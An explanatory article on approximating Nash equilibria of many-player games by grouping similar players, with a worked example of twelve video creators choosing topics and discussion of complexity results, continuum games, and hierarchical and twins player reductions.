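# Approximating equilibria of large games by grouping similar players

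## Why are large games hard to solve, and what does grouping players do about it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the choices of others as well as its own, such as sellers setting prices in the same market or commuters picking routes through the same town. Analysts usually look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no participant would want to change only its own choice. A computer can find one almost instantly when there are two participants with a few options each. But a game with hundreds or millions of participants is usually too large to write down, let alone solve.

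One remedy is to sort similar players into a few groups, solve a small game between the groups, and give each player its group's strategy. The result is usually an approximation, so anyone who uses it needs to know how close it is to an equilibrium of the original game.

### Players, payoffs and regret

In a small example, the creator game, twelve creators on a video platform each choose one topic, A or B. On the platform, 720 users want A and 480 want B. The creators who choose a topic split its audience equally, and each creator cares only about the size of its own audience.

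The creators are the players. Each has two pure strategies, A and B, and a profile lists one strategy for each player. A player's payoff is the number it tries to maximize, which here is its audience. If seven creators serve A, each of them gets 720/7, or about 102.9 users, and each of the five on B gets 96. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and its payoff is then an average over the possible outcomes. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) collect these standard definitions in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* for games that analysts study by simulation.

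A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. In the creator game, if k creators serve A, each earns 720/k and would earn 480/(13 − k) by moving to B, so it stays as long as k is at most 7.8. A creator on B earns 480/(12 − k) and would earn 720/(k + 1) by moving to A, so it stays as long as k is at least 6.8. Only k = 7 satisfies both conditions, so every pure equilibrium has seven creators on A and five on B. There are 792 such equilibria, one for each way to choose the seven. The creators on A earn more than those on B, but a creator that left B would be the eighth on A and would get 90 users instead of 96.

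Regret is the most that one player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In the profile with eight creators on A and four on B, each creator on A gets 90 users and would get 96 on B, so its regret is 6. Each creator on B gets 120 users and would get only 80 on A, so its regret is 0. Across all twelve players, the maximum regret is 6 and the average is 4. Many papers call one or the other of these quantities exploitability. An approximate Nash equilibrium is a profile whose maximum regret is at most a stated amount, usually written ε, so this profile is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 6. Whether 6 is small depends on the scale, since it is under 1 per cent of the largest audience possible in the game but nearly 7 per cent of the 90 users each creator on A gets.

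The gap between average and maximum regret can be much wider than that. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, also use a weaker notion of approximate equilibrium, in which a fraction η of the players may gain more than ε by changing strategy. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the average regret can then reach (1 − η)ε + η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1 it can reach 0.109, because the bound allows a tenth of the players to each miss out on a gain of nearly 1.

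The creator game also has a symmetric equilibrium, one in which all players use the same strategy. Suppose every creator picks A with probability p. At least one of the twelve then serves A with probability 1 − (1 − p)^12, and whenever someone does, all 720 users find a creator. The expected audience for A is therefore 720 × (1 − (1 − p)^12). Twelve creators share it, and each is on A a fraction p of the time, so a creator that chooses A can expect

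60 × (1 − (1 − p)^12) / p users,

and by the same reasoning a creator that chooses B can expect

40 × (1 − p^12) / (1 − p) users.

These two numbers are deviation payoffs, meaning what one player earns from a given action while everyone else keeps to the profile. A creator will randomise only if they are equal. At p = 0.6 they are about 99.998 for A and 99.782 for B. B's is slightly lower because, about once in 460 plays, all twelve creators choose A and nobody gets the B audience. Raising p slightly, to about 0.6005, makes both payoffs about 99.91. As p rises, A's payoff falls and B's increases, so they are equal at only one value of p, and this is the only symmetric equilibrium.

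Other equilibria combine the two patterns. In one, six creators always pick A, four always pick B, and the remaining two each pick A with probability about 0.79.

### How fast a game grows

A direct way to describe a game is a table that lists each player's payoff for every profile. If n players have m strategies each, there are m^n profiles. With a hundred players and five strategies each, there are 5^100 profiles, about 7.9 × 10^69, and the table needs a hundred payoffs for each.

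It often does not matter which player chooses which strategy. In a symmetric game, all players have the same strategies and payoff function, and payoffs depend only on how many players choose each strategy, so a profile is a list of counts. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, count the profiles by drawing each player as a dot and separating the strategies with bars. With n players and m strategies, there are n dots and m − 1 bars, and the number of profiles is the number of ways to choose which n of the n + m − 1 positions hold dots. That gives 4,598,126 profiles for a hundred players and five strategies, and 70 for four players and five strategies.

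Symmetry thus cuts the number of profiles by a factor of more than 10^60, but the size of the reduction depends on how many players are interchangeable. If the hundred players are fifty buyers and fifty sellers, interchangeable only within each group, the number of profiles rises to about 100 billion. If all hundred differ, it returns to 5^100.

Even millions of profiles are too many when each one takes a long time to evaluate. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, faced this problem when they entered a trading competition for software agents. Their game had only eight players, but they wanted to compare 35 strategies. One simulated game took ten minutes, and a reliable average required about a dozen games, so each profile took two hours. Evaluating every profile would have taken 4.5 trillion hours,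 which symmetry reduced to 236 million. A four-player stand-in for the game had 73,815 profiles, which would still take about seventeen years to evaluate on one machine. A two-player stand-in had 630, which would take less than eight weeks.

For symmetric games whose payoffs are quick to compute, grouping may be unnecessary. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, store one payoff for each combination of a player's strategy and the number of opponents choosing each strategy, and they organize the calculation so that equilibrium searches run roughly ten thousand times faster. This makes it practical to solve games with dozens to hundreds of players directly. A game with a hundred players and five strategies requires storing about 22 million numbers, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The searches can fail to find an equilibrium, so Wiedenbeck and Brinkman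 recommend restarting many times and checking the regret of any result. The case for grouping is strongest where players differ, where payoffs come from slow simulations or scarce records, or where there are too many strategies to store even these payoffs.

Differences between players can make a game hard to solve even when payoffs depend only on how many players choose each strategy. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, gives the example of commuters who care only about how many others take each road but who value their time differently. Each commuter needs a separate, though modest-sized, payoff table. If the number of strategies and the permitted error both stay fixed, algorithms find approximate equilibria in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Liu proves that if the permitted error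 shrinks to 1/n, the time grows faster than any fixed power of n, even with only three strategies. The proof relies on the standard assumption that a problem called End-of-Line takes exponential time to solve. End-of-Line is the problem of starting from one end of a path in an enormous network and finding another end.

The same assumption underlies results on games with few players. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) used it to show that, for some fixed error, no polynomial-time method finds approximate equilibria in all two-player games. Deng and colleagues extended this result to every fixed error below 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1, for games with a sufficiently large constant number of players. (At error 1, every profile qualifies.) Their hard games are symmetric, and the result holds even if a fixed fraction of players may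 exceed the allowed error. Recent preprints from OpenAI and from Anthropic's model Claude report refutations of a better-known relative of the assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for the logic problem 3-SAT. As Deng and colleagues note, the preprints do not directly contradict the End-of-Line version, because the reported savings in running time are small enough that it already allows for them.

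So even a game with few players can be hard to solve in the worst case. But grouping can shorten the table, and an algorithm whose running time grows steeply with the table's length may still finish quickly on 70 rows.

Rubinstein also showed that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can only look up payoffs one profile at a time needs a number of lookups exponential in the number of players, even to find an approximate equilibrium. This result applies more directly than the first to learning payoffs by simulation. No grouping method avoids this limit for all games, so grouping can work only on games with some regularity to exploit, such as similarity between players.

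### The procedure in five steps

Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2008), in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, apply the whole procedure to games such as one in which a hundred vendors choose where to set up stalls. A lemonade seller and a beer seller are different players, but both gain from a sandwich stall next door and lose from another drinks stall. The full game is the original game with all its players, and the reduced game is the smaller one that the analyst solves in its place. The procedure has the following steps.

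1. Choose the groups. A group is a set of players whom the analyst treats as alike in the reduced game and to whom the solution assigns one strategy. Ficici and colleagues look for players who earn similar payoffs from the same action and who affect others in similar ways.
2. Build the reduced game. It has a few players, and its payoffs come from the full game, through a formula, a simulator or records of past play. A rule that turns the payoffs of many players into those of a few is a player reduction.
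3. Solve the reduced game for an equilibrium with any standard method.
4. Lift the solution. Each player of the full game receives the strategy found for its group, and the resulting list of strategies is the lifted profile.
5. Measure the regret of the lifted profile in the full game.

Suppose that a hundred players, each with five strategies, fall into four groups, and the reduced game has one player per group. If the four groups have different payoffs, the reduced game has 5^4 = 625 profiles. It has 70 only if the groups are interchangeable.

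The last step is feasible even though it takes place in the game that was too large to write down, because checking a profile takes far less computation than finding one. As Wellman and colleagues explain in their survey, the regret of a profile depends only on the payoffs in that profile and in those that differ from it by one player's move. For a pure profile of a hundred players with five strategies each, that means 400 alternatives. Mixed strategies require checking more profiles, often by random sampling, but an analyst can still estimate the regret of a lifted profile without computing the rest of the payoff table.

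The check matters because, as Wellman and colleagues warned when they introduced their reduction, an equilibrium of the reduced game may be arbitrarily far from equilibrium in the full game. In a crude example from the creator game, all twelve creators form one group and choose as a bloc. Each creator gets 60 users if the bloc serves A and 40 if it serves B, so the bloc serves A. The lifted profile therefore has all twelve creators serving A. Any one of them could then move to B and have all 480 users there to itself, so the regret is 420.

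The twelve creators are identical, so the error comes from how the reduced game treats the group. Ficici and colleagues point out that a group is a collection of separate decision makers, and what suits all of them together may not suit any one of them. If we instead evaluate one creator's choice against the behaviour of the other eleven in the reduced game, the same single group gives the symmetric equilibrium, p ≈ 0.6005, and the lifted profile has zero regret.

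Even this sound version misses some equilibria. Everyone in a group gets the same strategy, so a single group of twelve can't produce any of the 792 pure equilibria. To find one, the analyst would have to split the creators into groups of seven and five, although nothing distinguishes them. Grouping therefore affects which equilibria an analyst can find, as well as how accurately.

### Other ways to shrink a game

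Game theorists have several other ways to make games smaller, many of which they call abstraction. Most of these methods don't change the number of players.

An analyst can make a game smaller by deleting strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy of the same player does better whatever the opponents do. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that removing such strategies one after another leaves a smaller game that still contains an equilibrium of the original. The survey by Wellman and colleagues gives an example with three bidders in a series of auctions, each of whom may bid 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next item would add to its winnings. Bidding 70 per cent is dominated. Once that option is removed, bidding 50 per cent is dominated too, so only the lowest bid remains, though the game still has three bidders. Any equilibrium that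 remains after dominated strategies are deleted is an exact equilibrium of the original game, a guarantee that grouping lacks. The guarantee does not hold when an analyst drops strategies merely because there are too many to consider.

An analyst can also group what a player observes. In poker, a player sees only their own cards, and a complete strategy needs a plan for every hand they might hold. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, study the last betting round of two-player Texas hold'em, where there are 1,081 possible private hands. They sort the hands into 20, 50 or 200 buckets and play every hand in a bucket the same way. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) describes solving the smaller game, then converting its solution into a strategy for the full game by giving every hand in a bucket the same probabilities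 over actions. This description would also fit grouped players.

The two techniques have the same trade-off. With the most careful version of Li and Huang's method, average regret fell from about 0.5 per cent of the pot with 20 buckets to 0.14 per cent with 200, and one would hope for a similar improvement from using more groups of players.

Grouping players differs from these abstractions in whose interests the merger affects. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) defines the abstractions as mergers of different situations, or different actions, belonging to the same player. Two poker hands in one bucket belong to the same player, who does worse if the bucket is too coarse. Two vendors in one group have separate incomes, and either can abandon the group's strategy if it suits the other vendor better. Regret, measured for each player separately, is therefore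 the natural test of a grouping.

### Why the users disappear and the creators stay

The 1,200 users in the creator game were not counted as players. If each user were also a player, choosing between watching A and watching B, the game would have 1,212 players and 2^1212 profiles, a number with 365 digits. With only the creators as players, it has 4,096 profiles, or 13 if we record only how many creators serve A. Leaving out the users loses nothing, for two reasons.

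A user who wants A has nothing to gain from watching B, whatever the other users and the creators do, so that user's behaviour is known before the game is solved. Users affect creators' payoffs only through the size of each creator's audience, and swapping any two users who want A leaves every audience the same size. The analyst can therefore replace the 1,200 users with two numbers, 720 and 480, without any error.

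The creators are just as interchangeable, so 13 counts can stand for 4,096 profiles. But their behaviour is not known in advance, because a creator's best topic depends on where the others go. If six of the other eleven serve A, a creator gets 102.9 users on A and 80 on B. If eight of them do, it gets 80 on A and 120 on B. A single creator's move also has a noticeable effect on the others. When one moves from B to A in the seven-five equilibrium, the audience of every creator already on A drops from 102.9 to 90. An analyst can describe the creators by counts and give them all one strategy, but the reduced game must still include at least one creator that chooses a topic and whose choice affects its own audience.

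## What must be true of players before they can be merged?

The twelve creators can share a strategy because any two of them can trade places without affecting anybody else. If a creator on A and a creator on B exchange topics, they exchange audiences too, and the other ten keep theirs. This only works if all twelve have the same strategies to choose from, the same payoff function and the same effect on others.

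Players in a group must also have similar effects on others. Suppose that one creator is a star, who counts double whenever creators split an audience. The star chooses between the same two topics as everyone else and also wants as many users as possible. With the star and six ordinary creators on A, the 720 users there fall into eight shares of 90, and the star takes two of them. If the star then trades places with an ordinary creator on B, topic A has seven ordinary creators with 102.9 users each. The six who stayed each gain 12.9 users, even though there are still seven creators on A and five on B, so the star needs its own group.

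### Identical players

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in which interchangeable players use the same strategy. The proof relies on a rule for revising a strategy profile. For each pure strategy, the rule takes the player's gain from switching to it, counting a loss as zero, and adds that gain to the strategy's current probability. It then rescales each player's probabilities so that they sum to one. If the rule leaves a profile unchanged, no player can gain by switching, so the profile is an equilibrium.

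The rule does not depend on players' names, so interchangeable players who start with the same strategy also finish with the same one. For instance, when all twelve creators pick A with probability 0.5, A is worth about 120 users and B about 80, and the rule raises the probability of A equally for all twelve. Nash then applied Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. The average of two symmetric profiles is also symmetric, so the theorem also applies to the set of symmetric profiles alone, and the unchanged point in that set is a symmetric equilibrium.

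The same reasoning covers games with several roles. In a market with fifty identical buyers and fifty identical sellers, a buyer can swap places with another buyer but not with a seller. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies equilibria that respect whichever swaps the analyst specifies. If the analyst specifies all swaps among buyers and all swaps among sellers, there is an equilibrium in which every buyer uses one strategy and every seller uses another.

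Tewolde and colleagues also show that the time needed to find an equilibrium of this kind grows as a power of the game's size, with an exponent that depends on the number of distinct actions. If a hundred players with five strategies each form four groups of identical members, only twenty of their 500 actions are distinct. Merging therefore helps most when it leaves few groups, each with few strategies.

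Nash's guarantee applies to games with finitely many pure strategies, in which players may randomise. A seller who can charge any price has infinitely many. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) gives conditions under which such games have a symmetric equilibrium even without randomising. In a pricing game, it is enough that prices lie in a fixed range, that profits change continuously with prices, and that a seller's profit never falls and then rises again as it raises its own price. Without such conditions, a symmetric game may have no symmetric equilibrium, and *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria* (Fey, 2011) gives two examples.

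### What a shared strategy leaves out

Requiring identical players to share a strategy rules out equilibria in which they use different strategies, and those equilibria are sometimes better for the players. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and both get −10. The only equilibrium with a shared strategy is for each to swerve with probability 0.9, which gives each driver an average payoff of −0.1. In an equilibrium where one driver always swerves and the other never does, their payoffs add up to 0 instead of −0.2, and they never crash.

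But the drivers would have to agree on who swerves. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, if each driver acts according to the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and get −10. So a shared strategy may be a realistic description of identical players who have no way to tell themselves apart. If they do have a way, such as a rule that the car on the left gives way, the analyst can use it to put them in separate groups.

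When the twelve creators in the creator game share a strategy, they end up with an average of 1,198.9 users between them, only slightly fewer than the 1,200 in the seven-five equilibria. But they split seven-five only about 23 per cent of the time. Otherwise, at least one creator would want to change topic after seeing where the others had gone.

### Players who differ in what they want

Few real players are interchangeable in every respect. A weaker requirement is that players affect others in the same way, even if they want different things. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) gives the example of researchers deciding whether to attend a conference. One might most like a conference of 200 people, then one of 1,000, then one of 20, and another might rank them in the opposite order. The game is anonymous if they care only about how many others attend,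 not which ones. The paper also allows for types of player, such as students and senior colleagues. Payoffs then depend on how many players of each type choose each strategy.

Members of a group need to be alike both in how they affect other players and in their own tastes. For example, two researchers with opposite tastes count the same towards attendance, but they should not share a strategy. *Behavioral Conformity in Games with Many Players* (Wooders, Cartwright and Selten, 2005) separates a player's "crowding type", the characteristics that directly affect others, from its tastes, which affect only the player itself.

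Differences in taste also make anonymous games harder to solve. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou note that an algorithm can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time if the players are identical and have few strategies. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) shows that when each player has its own payoff function, seven strategies are enough to make near-exact equilibria as hard to find as in general games. Rougher approximations are easier to find. For games with n players, *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) gives a polynomial-time method whose error is only slightly above 1/n. It also shows that a polynomial-time method with error slightly below 1/n would lead to a method that can reach any error above zero, in time polynomial in n and 1/error.

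All this assumes that there are few strategies. Otherwise anonymity barely restricts the game, because any game can be made anonymous with a trick that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou describe. Each strategy includes a player's name, and players are penalized for giving the wrong one. The counts then show who did what, but the list of strategies becomes much longer.

In an aggregative game, players can also differ in how much they affect others. Each player's action adds to one or more totals, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and the totals. The star creator, for example, adds two to the total for its topic, while the others each add one. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of investors, whose orders add up to an imbalance between buyers and sellers that determines a stock's price.

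Cummings and colleagues also bound how much players can lose by ignoring their own effect on the totals. Suppose no player can change any total by more than γ, and payoffs change by no more than the totals do. If every player's action is the best one when the totals are held fixed, no player can gain more than γ by switching to another action.

With only twelve creators, a player's own effect is too big to ignore. In the seven-five equilibrium, creators on B don't move to A, where audiences are larger, only because their own move would shrink those audiences. With a thousand times as many creators and users, 7,200 creators could serve A and 4,800 could serve B, and each would have 100 users. A creator that moved from B to A would get 99.99 users.

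### From many players to infinitely many

Since one player's effect shrinks as the game grows, theorists often assume it is zero. A continuum game has infinitely many players, like the points on a line, and none of them can change the share of players choosing each action. *Equilibrium Points of Nonatomic Games* (Schmeidler, 1973) introduced this approach. According to *Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information* (Kalai and Shmaya, 2013), the main result is that such games have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

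A continuum can also remove the variety of equilibria that smaller games have. The creator game is a crowding game, in which an action's payoff falls as more players choose it. Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, proves that in the continuum version, every equilibrium has the same share of players on each action and gives the players the same payoffs. In the creator game, that share is 60 per cent on A. The 792 pure equilibria of the twelve-creator version are already close, with 58.3 per cent on A.

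In Milchtaich's model, a representative player stands for many identical players, and its mixed strategy gives the proportion of them who choose each action. A strategy of "60 per cent A" can therefore mean that each player chooses A with probability 0.6 or that 60 per cent of them always choose A. With a continuum of players, the payoffs are the same either way.

A continuum model replaces the random share of players choosing each action with its expected value, which works if players randomise independently. Kalai and Shmaya discuss donors to a charity who each want to give more than 90 per cent of the other donors do. If the others decide independently, a donor can work out roughly what the 90 per cent mark will be. But if everyone's generosity depends on an unknown common factor, such as the state of the economy, the mark stays uncertain no matter how many donors there are.

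Real games have finitely many players, so an analyst who solves a continuum game still needs to know whether its strategies work in a finite game. Chen, Wu and Xu (2025) study this in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*. Each player in the finite game copies the equilibrium strategy of the continuum players who have the same payoff function. The continuum game is therefore the reduced game, and the copied strategies form a lifted profile.

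Their main example has drivers choosing between two roads. The travel time on the wide road equals the share of drivers who use it, and the travel time on the narrow road is twice the share who use that one. In the continuum game, a third of the drivers take the narrow road, and both roads take 2/3. If n drivers each take the narrow road with probability 1/3, the expected time is (2n + 4)/(3n) on the narrow road and (2n + 1)/(3n) on the wide one, because a driver adds twice as much to their own travel time on the narrow road. A driver who always took the wide road would save 1/(3n) on average, which is about 0.0004 with 900 drivers.

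Chen and colleagues prove that the error disappears in the same way in a broad class of games, as long as the mix of players in the finite games approaches the mix in the continuum. They use a weaker notion of approximate equilibrium, in which a shrinking fraction of players may still have large regret. The result also requires that, for almost all players, those with nearly the same payoff function have nearly the same strategy. This continuity condition holds automatically if there are only finitely many kinds of player, which helps when grouping players.

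To show why they need the condition, Chen and colleagues number players from 0 to 1 and have each choose action 0 or 1. A player does better the further its action is from the share of players choosing 1. Players with rational numbers always choose 1, and the others randomise so that the overall share is one half. This is an equilibrium of the continuum game, where the players with rational numbers have no weight. But if a finite game has players numbered 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, all the numbers are rational, so every player chooses 1. Any one of them could then gain (1 − 1/n)² by switching to 0, which is about 0.98 in a game of a hundred players. The example is contrived, but it shows that an equilibrium of the continuum game can be useless for the finite game if it treats near-identical players in completely different ways.

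Chen and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, the pure profile that results once players have drawn their actions is an approximate equilibrium with a probability that approaches one. This may take more players, though. With 900 drivers, it would be normal for 314 to take the narrow road instead of 300. The narrow road would then be slower than the wide road by about 0.05, more than a hundred times the 0.0004 that a driver could expect to save before the actions are drawn.

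Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, had already proved a related result about exact equilibria of finite games. With enough players, the equilibria of a game in which everyone moves at once remain approximate equilibria even if some players move later, see what others did, make announcements or revise their choices. This is useful for grouping because a reduced game usually leaves out such details. Kalai's 2002 draft of the paper illustrates the result with people choosing between two computers. Each person is equally likely to prefer either one, and gets 0.1 for choosing their favourite plus 0.9 times the proportion of others who make the same choice. Everyone choosing their favourite is an equilibrium. The chance that a person would have done better to switch is 38 per cent with ten other people, 14 per cent with a hundred and about 0.02 per cent with a thousand.

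Kalai's theorem requires each player's payoff to depend only on their own type and action and on the proportions of types and actions among the others. Buyers and sellers can therefore be two types, much like two groups. Players' types must be independent of one another. A small enough change in the proportions must also have only a small effect on payoffs, uniformly across all players and all games in the family. The probability that anyone can gain more than a given amount then falls exponentially with the number of players.

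### Players who are only similar

Most groups will contain players with slightly different payoffs. *Some First Results for Noncooperative Pregames* (Wooders, Selten and Cartwright, 2001) proves that a large enough game has an approximate equilibrium in which similar players all use the same pure strategy. The number of groups needed depends on the permitted error but not on the number of players.

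However, the theorem does not specify where to draw the boundaries between groups. Carmona (2007), in *Intermediate Preferences and Behavioral Conformity in Large Games*, describes a city with two bridges, one of which has a better view. Drivers differ in how much they care about the view and about congestion, and each weight is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a driver takes the scenic bridge if their weight on the view is more than half their weight on congestion, which is true of three-quarters of drivers. Two groups are therefore enough for infinitely many different drivers. But the boundary between them depends on how crowded each bridge is, which the analyst learns only by solving the game. Almost identical drivers can also take different bridges if they are on opposite sides of the boundary.

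Something similar happens if half of the 12,000 creators enjoy making videos on A and value this as much as one extra user. In equilibrium, all 6,000 of them serve A, along with about 1,200 of the others. If an analyst merged all the creators and used their average taste, each would serve A with probability of about 0.6. This is wrong about which creators serve A, but no creator could gain more than about 0.3 users by leaving the merged strategy, because the creators it misplaces hardly care which topic they serve.

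Based on these results, an analyst who wants to merge similar players should look for four things:

- Members of a group earn nearly the same from the same action in the same circumstances.
- If two members exchange actions, everyone else's payoff stays nearly the same.
- No single player has much effect on anyone else's payoff.
- Payoffs depend on the share of each group that chooses each action, and they change smoothly as the shares change.

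The first two conditions make it reasonable to give the group one strategy. The last two matter when the analyst also treats the group as infinitely large or tracks only shares in the reduced game. Twelve identical creators can share a strategy exactly if the analyst works with exact counts, even though each creator has a large effect on the others.

A single influential player can break the third condition no matter how large the game is. In Kalai's draft, one expert chooses a computer and everyone else wants to match the expert's choice. If everyone chooses at once, it is an equilibrium for the others to pick at random. If the others see the expert's choice first, they all copy it. As more people join, the expert's share of the population shrinks towards zero, but the expert's effect on the others' payoffs does not shrink.

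### A threshold and a ring

Ten people can fund a project that goes ahead only if at least six of them contribute. If it goes ahead, it is worth 1 to each of the ten, whether or not they contributed. Contributing costs 0.2, even if the project doesn't go ahead. If exactly five people contribute, one more contribution would raise everyone else's payoff by 1.

The ten people are identical, so they can still share a strategy. With exact counts, there are three symmetric equilibria: nobody contributes, each person contributes with probability about 0.435, or each person contributes with probability about 0.672. In the last two, each person has a 20 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, which is just enough to justify the cost of 0.2. If the analyst treats the group as infinitely large, one person's contribution can't change the share who contribute, so nobody has a reason to contribute and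 only the first equilibrium remains.

Expected values are misleading here as well. If everyone contributes with probability 0.6, the expected number of contributors is six, and a model that uses only this number would predict that the project goes ahead, when the chance of that is 63 per cent.

Adding players only partly solves the problem. If the project needs 600 of 1,000 people and each contributes with probability 0.6, one person has only about a 2.6 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. But everyone's payoff still jumps by 1 between 599 and 600 contributors, and the project is only slightly more likely to succeed than fail. However, Kalai's draft notes that payoffs need to be continuous only near the expected play of an equilibrium, so a 60 per cent threshold would matter little in a game where about 80 per cent contribute for other reasons.

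The shares of players choosing each action also don't always determine payoffs or whether an outcome is an equilibrium. For example, suppose twelve players on a ring each choose red or blue, and a player's payoff is the number of its two neighbours who chose the same colour. If the colours alternate around the ring, everybody gets 0, and any player could get 2 by switching. If six reds sit together and six blues sit together, the four players at the edges of the blocks get 1 and the other eight get 2, for an average of 1.67. No player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Half the players choose each colour in both cases, so a reduced game that records only shares represents them identically.

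All positions on the ring are equivalent, so Nash's theorem applies and symmetric equilibria exist. In one, everyone chooses each colour with probability one half. But not every pair of players on the ring can trade places while the rest stay where they are, as any two creators can. If a red player and a blue player swap seats, the payoffs of their old and new neighbours may all change. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou exclude this dependence on particular players when they assume that researchers don't care whether their own friends attend the conference.

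The problem remains in a larger ring. When everyone picks a colour at random, each player has a 25 per cent chance that both neighbours choose the other colour, and would then gain 2 by switching. In a ring of a million players, about 250,000 would be in this position. Kalai's theorem does not apply, because each neighbour determines half of a player's payoff however large the ring is.

### One representative or several?

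Economists have long argued about a more drastic merger, in which a single representative individual stands for all the households or firms in an economy. Alan Kirman criticised this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that even if each person maximises their own payoff, the group may not behave like any single maximiser. A representative that matches the group's current behaviour may still respond differently from the group when conditions change. Given two outcomes, it may even prefer the one that everyone it represents likes less.

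A representative player can respond wrongly to a price change. Suppose ten sellers have one item each, which costs five of them 2 to supply and the other five 10. If the price rises from 5 to 7, the number of items sold doesn't change, because the five low-cost sellers were already selling and the other five still would not. A representative seller with the average cost of 6 would sell nothing at a price of 5 and all ten items at 7.

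Two groups of sellers, one for each cost, would give the right answer at both prices. Using several groups can therefore answer part of Kirman's criticism, as long as the members of each group are sufficiently alike. But Kirman also objected that a model with one representative cannot represent the problem of coordinating separate people's decisions. Dividing players into groups restores the interaction between groups, but to restore the interaction within a group, the reduced game must also allow one member to change its action while the others keep theirs. On the ring, the game must also record who sits next to whom.

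## How is a small game built when each player stands for many?

The three main player reductions for groups of identical players all keep the full game's strategies and copy some of its payoffs into a smaller table. Only two of them let one member of a group change its action alone.

Suppose the full game has n players and m strategies, and the reduced game has r players. Each entry in the reduced game's payoff table is the payoff of one full-game player. To compute it, the analyst has to decide which strategies the other n − 1 full-game players choose, given that player's strategy and those of the other r − 1 reduced players.

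### Moving players in blocks

Hierarchical reduction, which Wellman and colleagues introduced in 2005, divides the n players into r equal blocks. Each reduced player chooses a strategy for a whole block and gets the payoff of one member. If c₁ reduced players choose the first strategy, c₂ the second and so on, a player on strategy s gets

u(s; (n/r)c₁, (n/r)c₂, …, (n/r)c_m),

where u is the full game's payoff function and the numbers after the semicolon are how many full-game players choose each strategy. For example, if five players stand for 25 and they split two, one and two over three strategies, the payoffs come from the full-game profile with ten, five and ten.

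Payoffs often change smoothly with the number of players on each strategy, so a few evenly spaced profiles may be enough. Each profile of the reduced game requires one profile of the full game. For a hundred players with five strategies, a four-player reduction needs 70 full-game profiles.

The blocks are equal only if r divides n. Otherwise, Wiedenbeck and Wellman round down the number of players on each strategy and give the leftover players, one each, to the strategies that come first in the list. For example, if five players stand for twelve and split across three strategies as 1, 3 and 1, the exact numbers are 2.4, 7.2 and 2.4, and rounding gives 3, 7 and 2.

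In the creator game, a two-player reduction has two blocks of six creators. If both blocks serve A, each creator gets 720/12 = 60 users. If they split, each creator on A gets 720/6 = 120 and each on B gets 480/6 = 80. If both serve B, each gets 480/12 = 40. Suppose that the other block serves A with probability q. A reduced player is indifferent between the topics when

60q + 120(1 − q) = 80q + 40(1 − q),

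which gives q = 0.8. In the lifted profile, every creator therefore picks A with probability 0.8, when the true symmetric equilibrium is about 0.6005.

By the formulas for deviation payoffs in the full game, when everyone picks A with probability 0.8, a creator can expect 60 × (1 − 0.2^12)/0.8 ≈ 75.0 users on A and 40 × (1 − 0.8^12)/0.2 ≈ 186.3 on B. The strategy itself earns 0.8 × 75.0 + 0.2 × 186.3 ≈ 97.3. Its regret is therefore 186.3 − 97.3 = 89.0, which means a creator could nearly double its audience by always serving B.

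This opportunity is missing from the reduced game because a reduced player always moves six creators to B together, so none of them ever gets more than 80 users there. In the full game, a creator can move to B alone. Only about two of its eleven rivals are there at any time, and it shares the 480 users with them.

The same problem produces a false pure equilibrium. With one block on each topic, the creators on B get 80 users each. They stay there in the reduced game because they would get only 60 each if their whole block moved to A. But a single creator who moved would be the seventh on A and would get 102.9.

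Hierarchical reduction can also miss real equilibria. Wiedenbeck and Wellman describe a game in which agents pay to create links and benefit from belonging to a well-connected network. If links are expensive, there may be an equilibrium in which nobody creates any, because one agent's links are not worth their cost. But a whole block might create enough links to make the network worthwhile, so the reduced game would not have this equilibrium. With other costs and benefits, the reduced game may have an equilibrium in which everyone creates links, because the network would collapse if a block stopped. This would not be an equilibrium of the full game, where a single agent could stop paying and still use the network.

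### One player against everyone else

The twins reduction of Ficici and colleagues represents a group of n players by two. When the analyst calculates one player's payoff, that player stands for a single member of the group and its twin stands for the other n − 1. A player that chooses s against a twin that chooses t therefore gets what one full-game player would earn from s if all the others chose t. With m strategies, this requires m² full-game profiles, or 25 for a hundred players with five strategies. The reduction places no divisibility condition on n.

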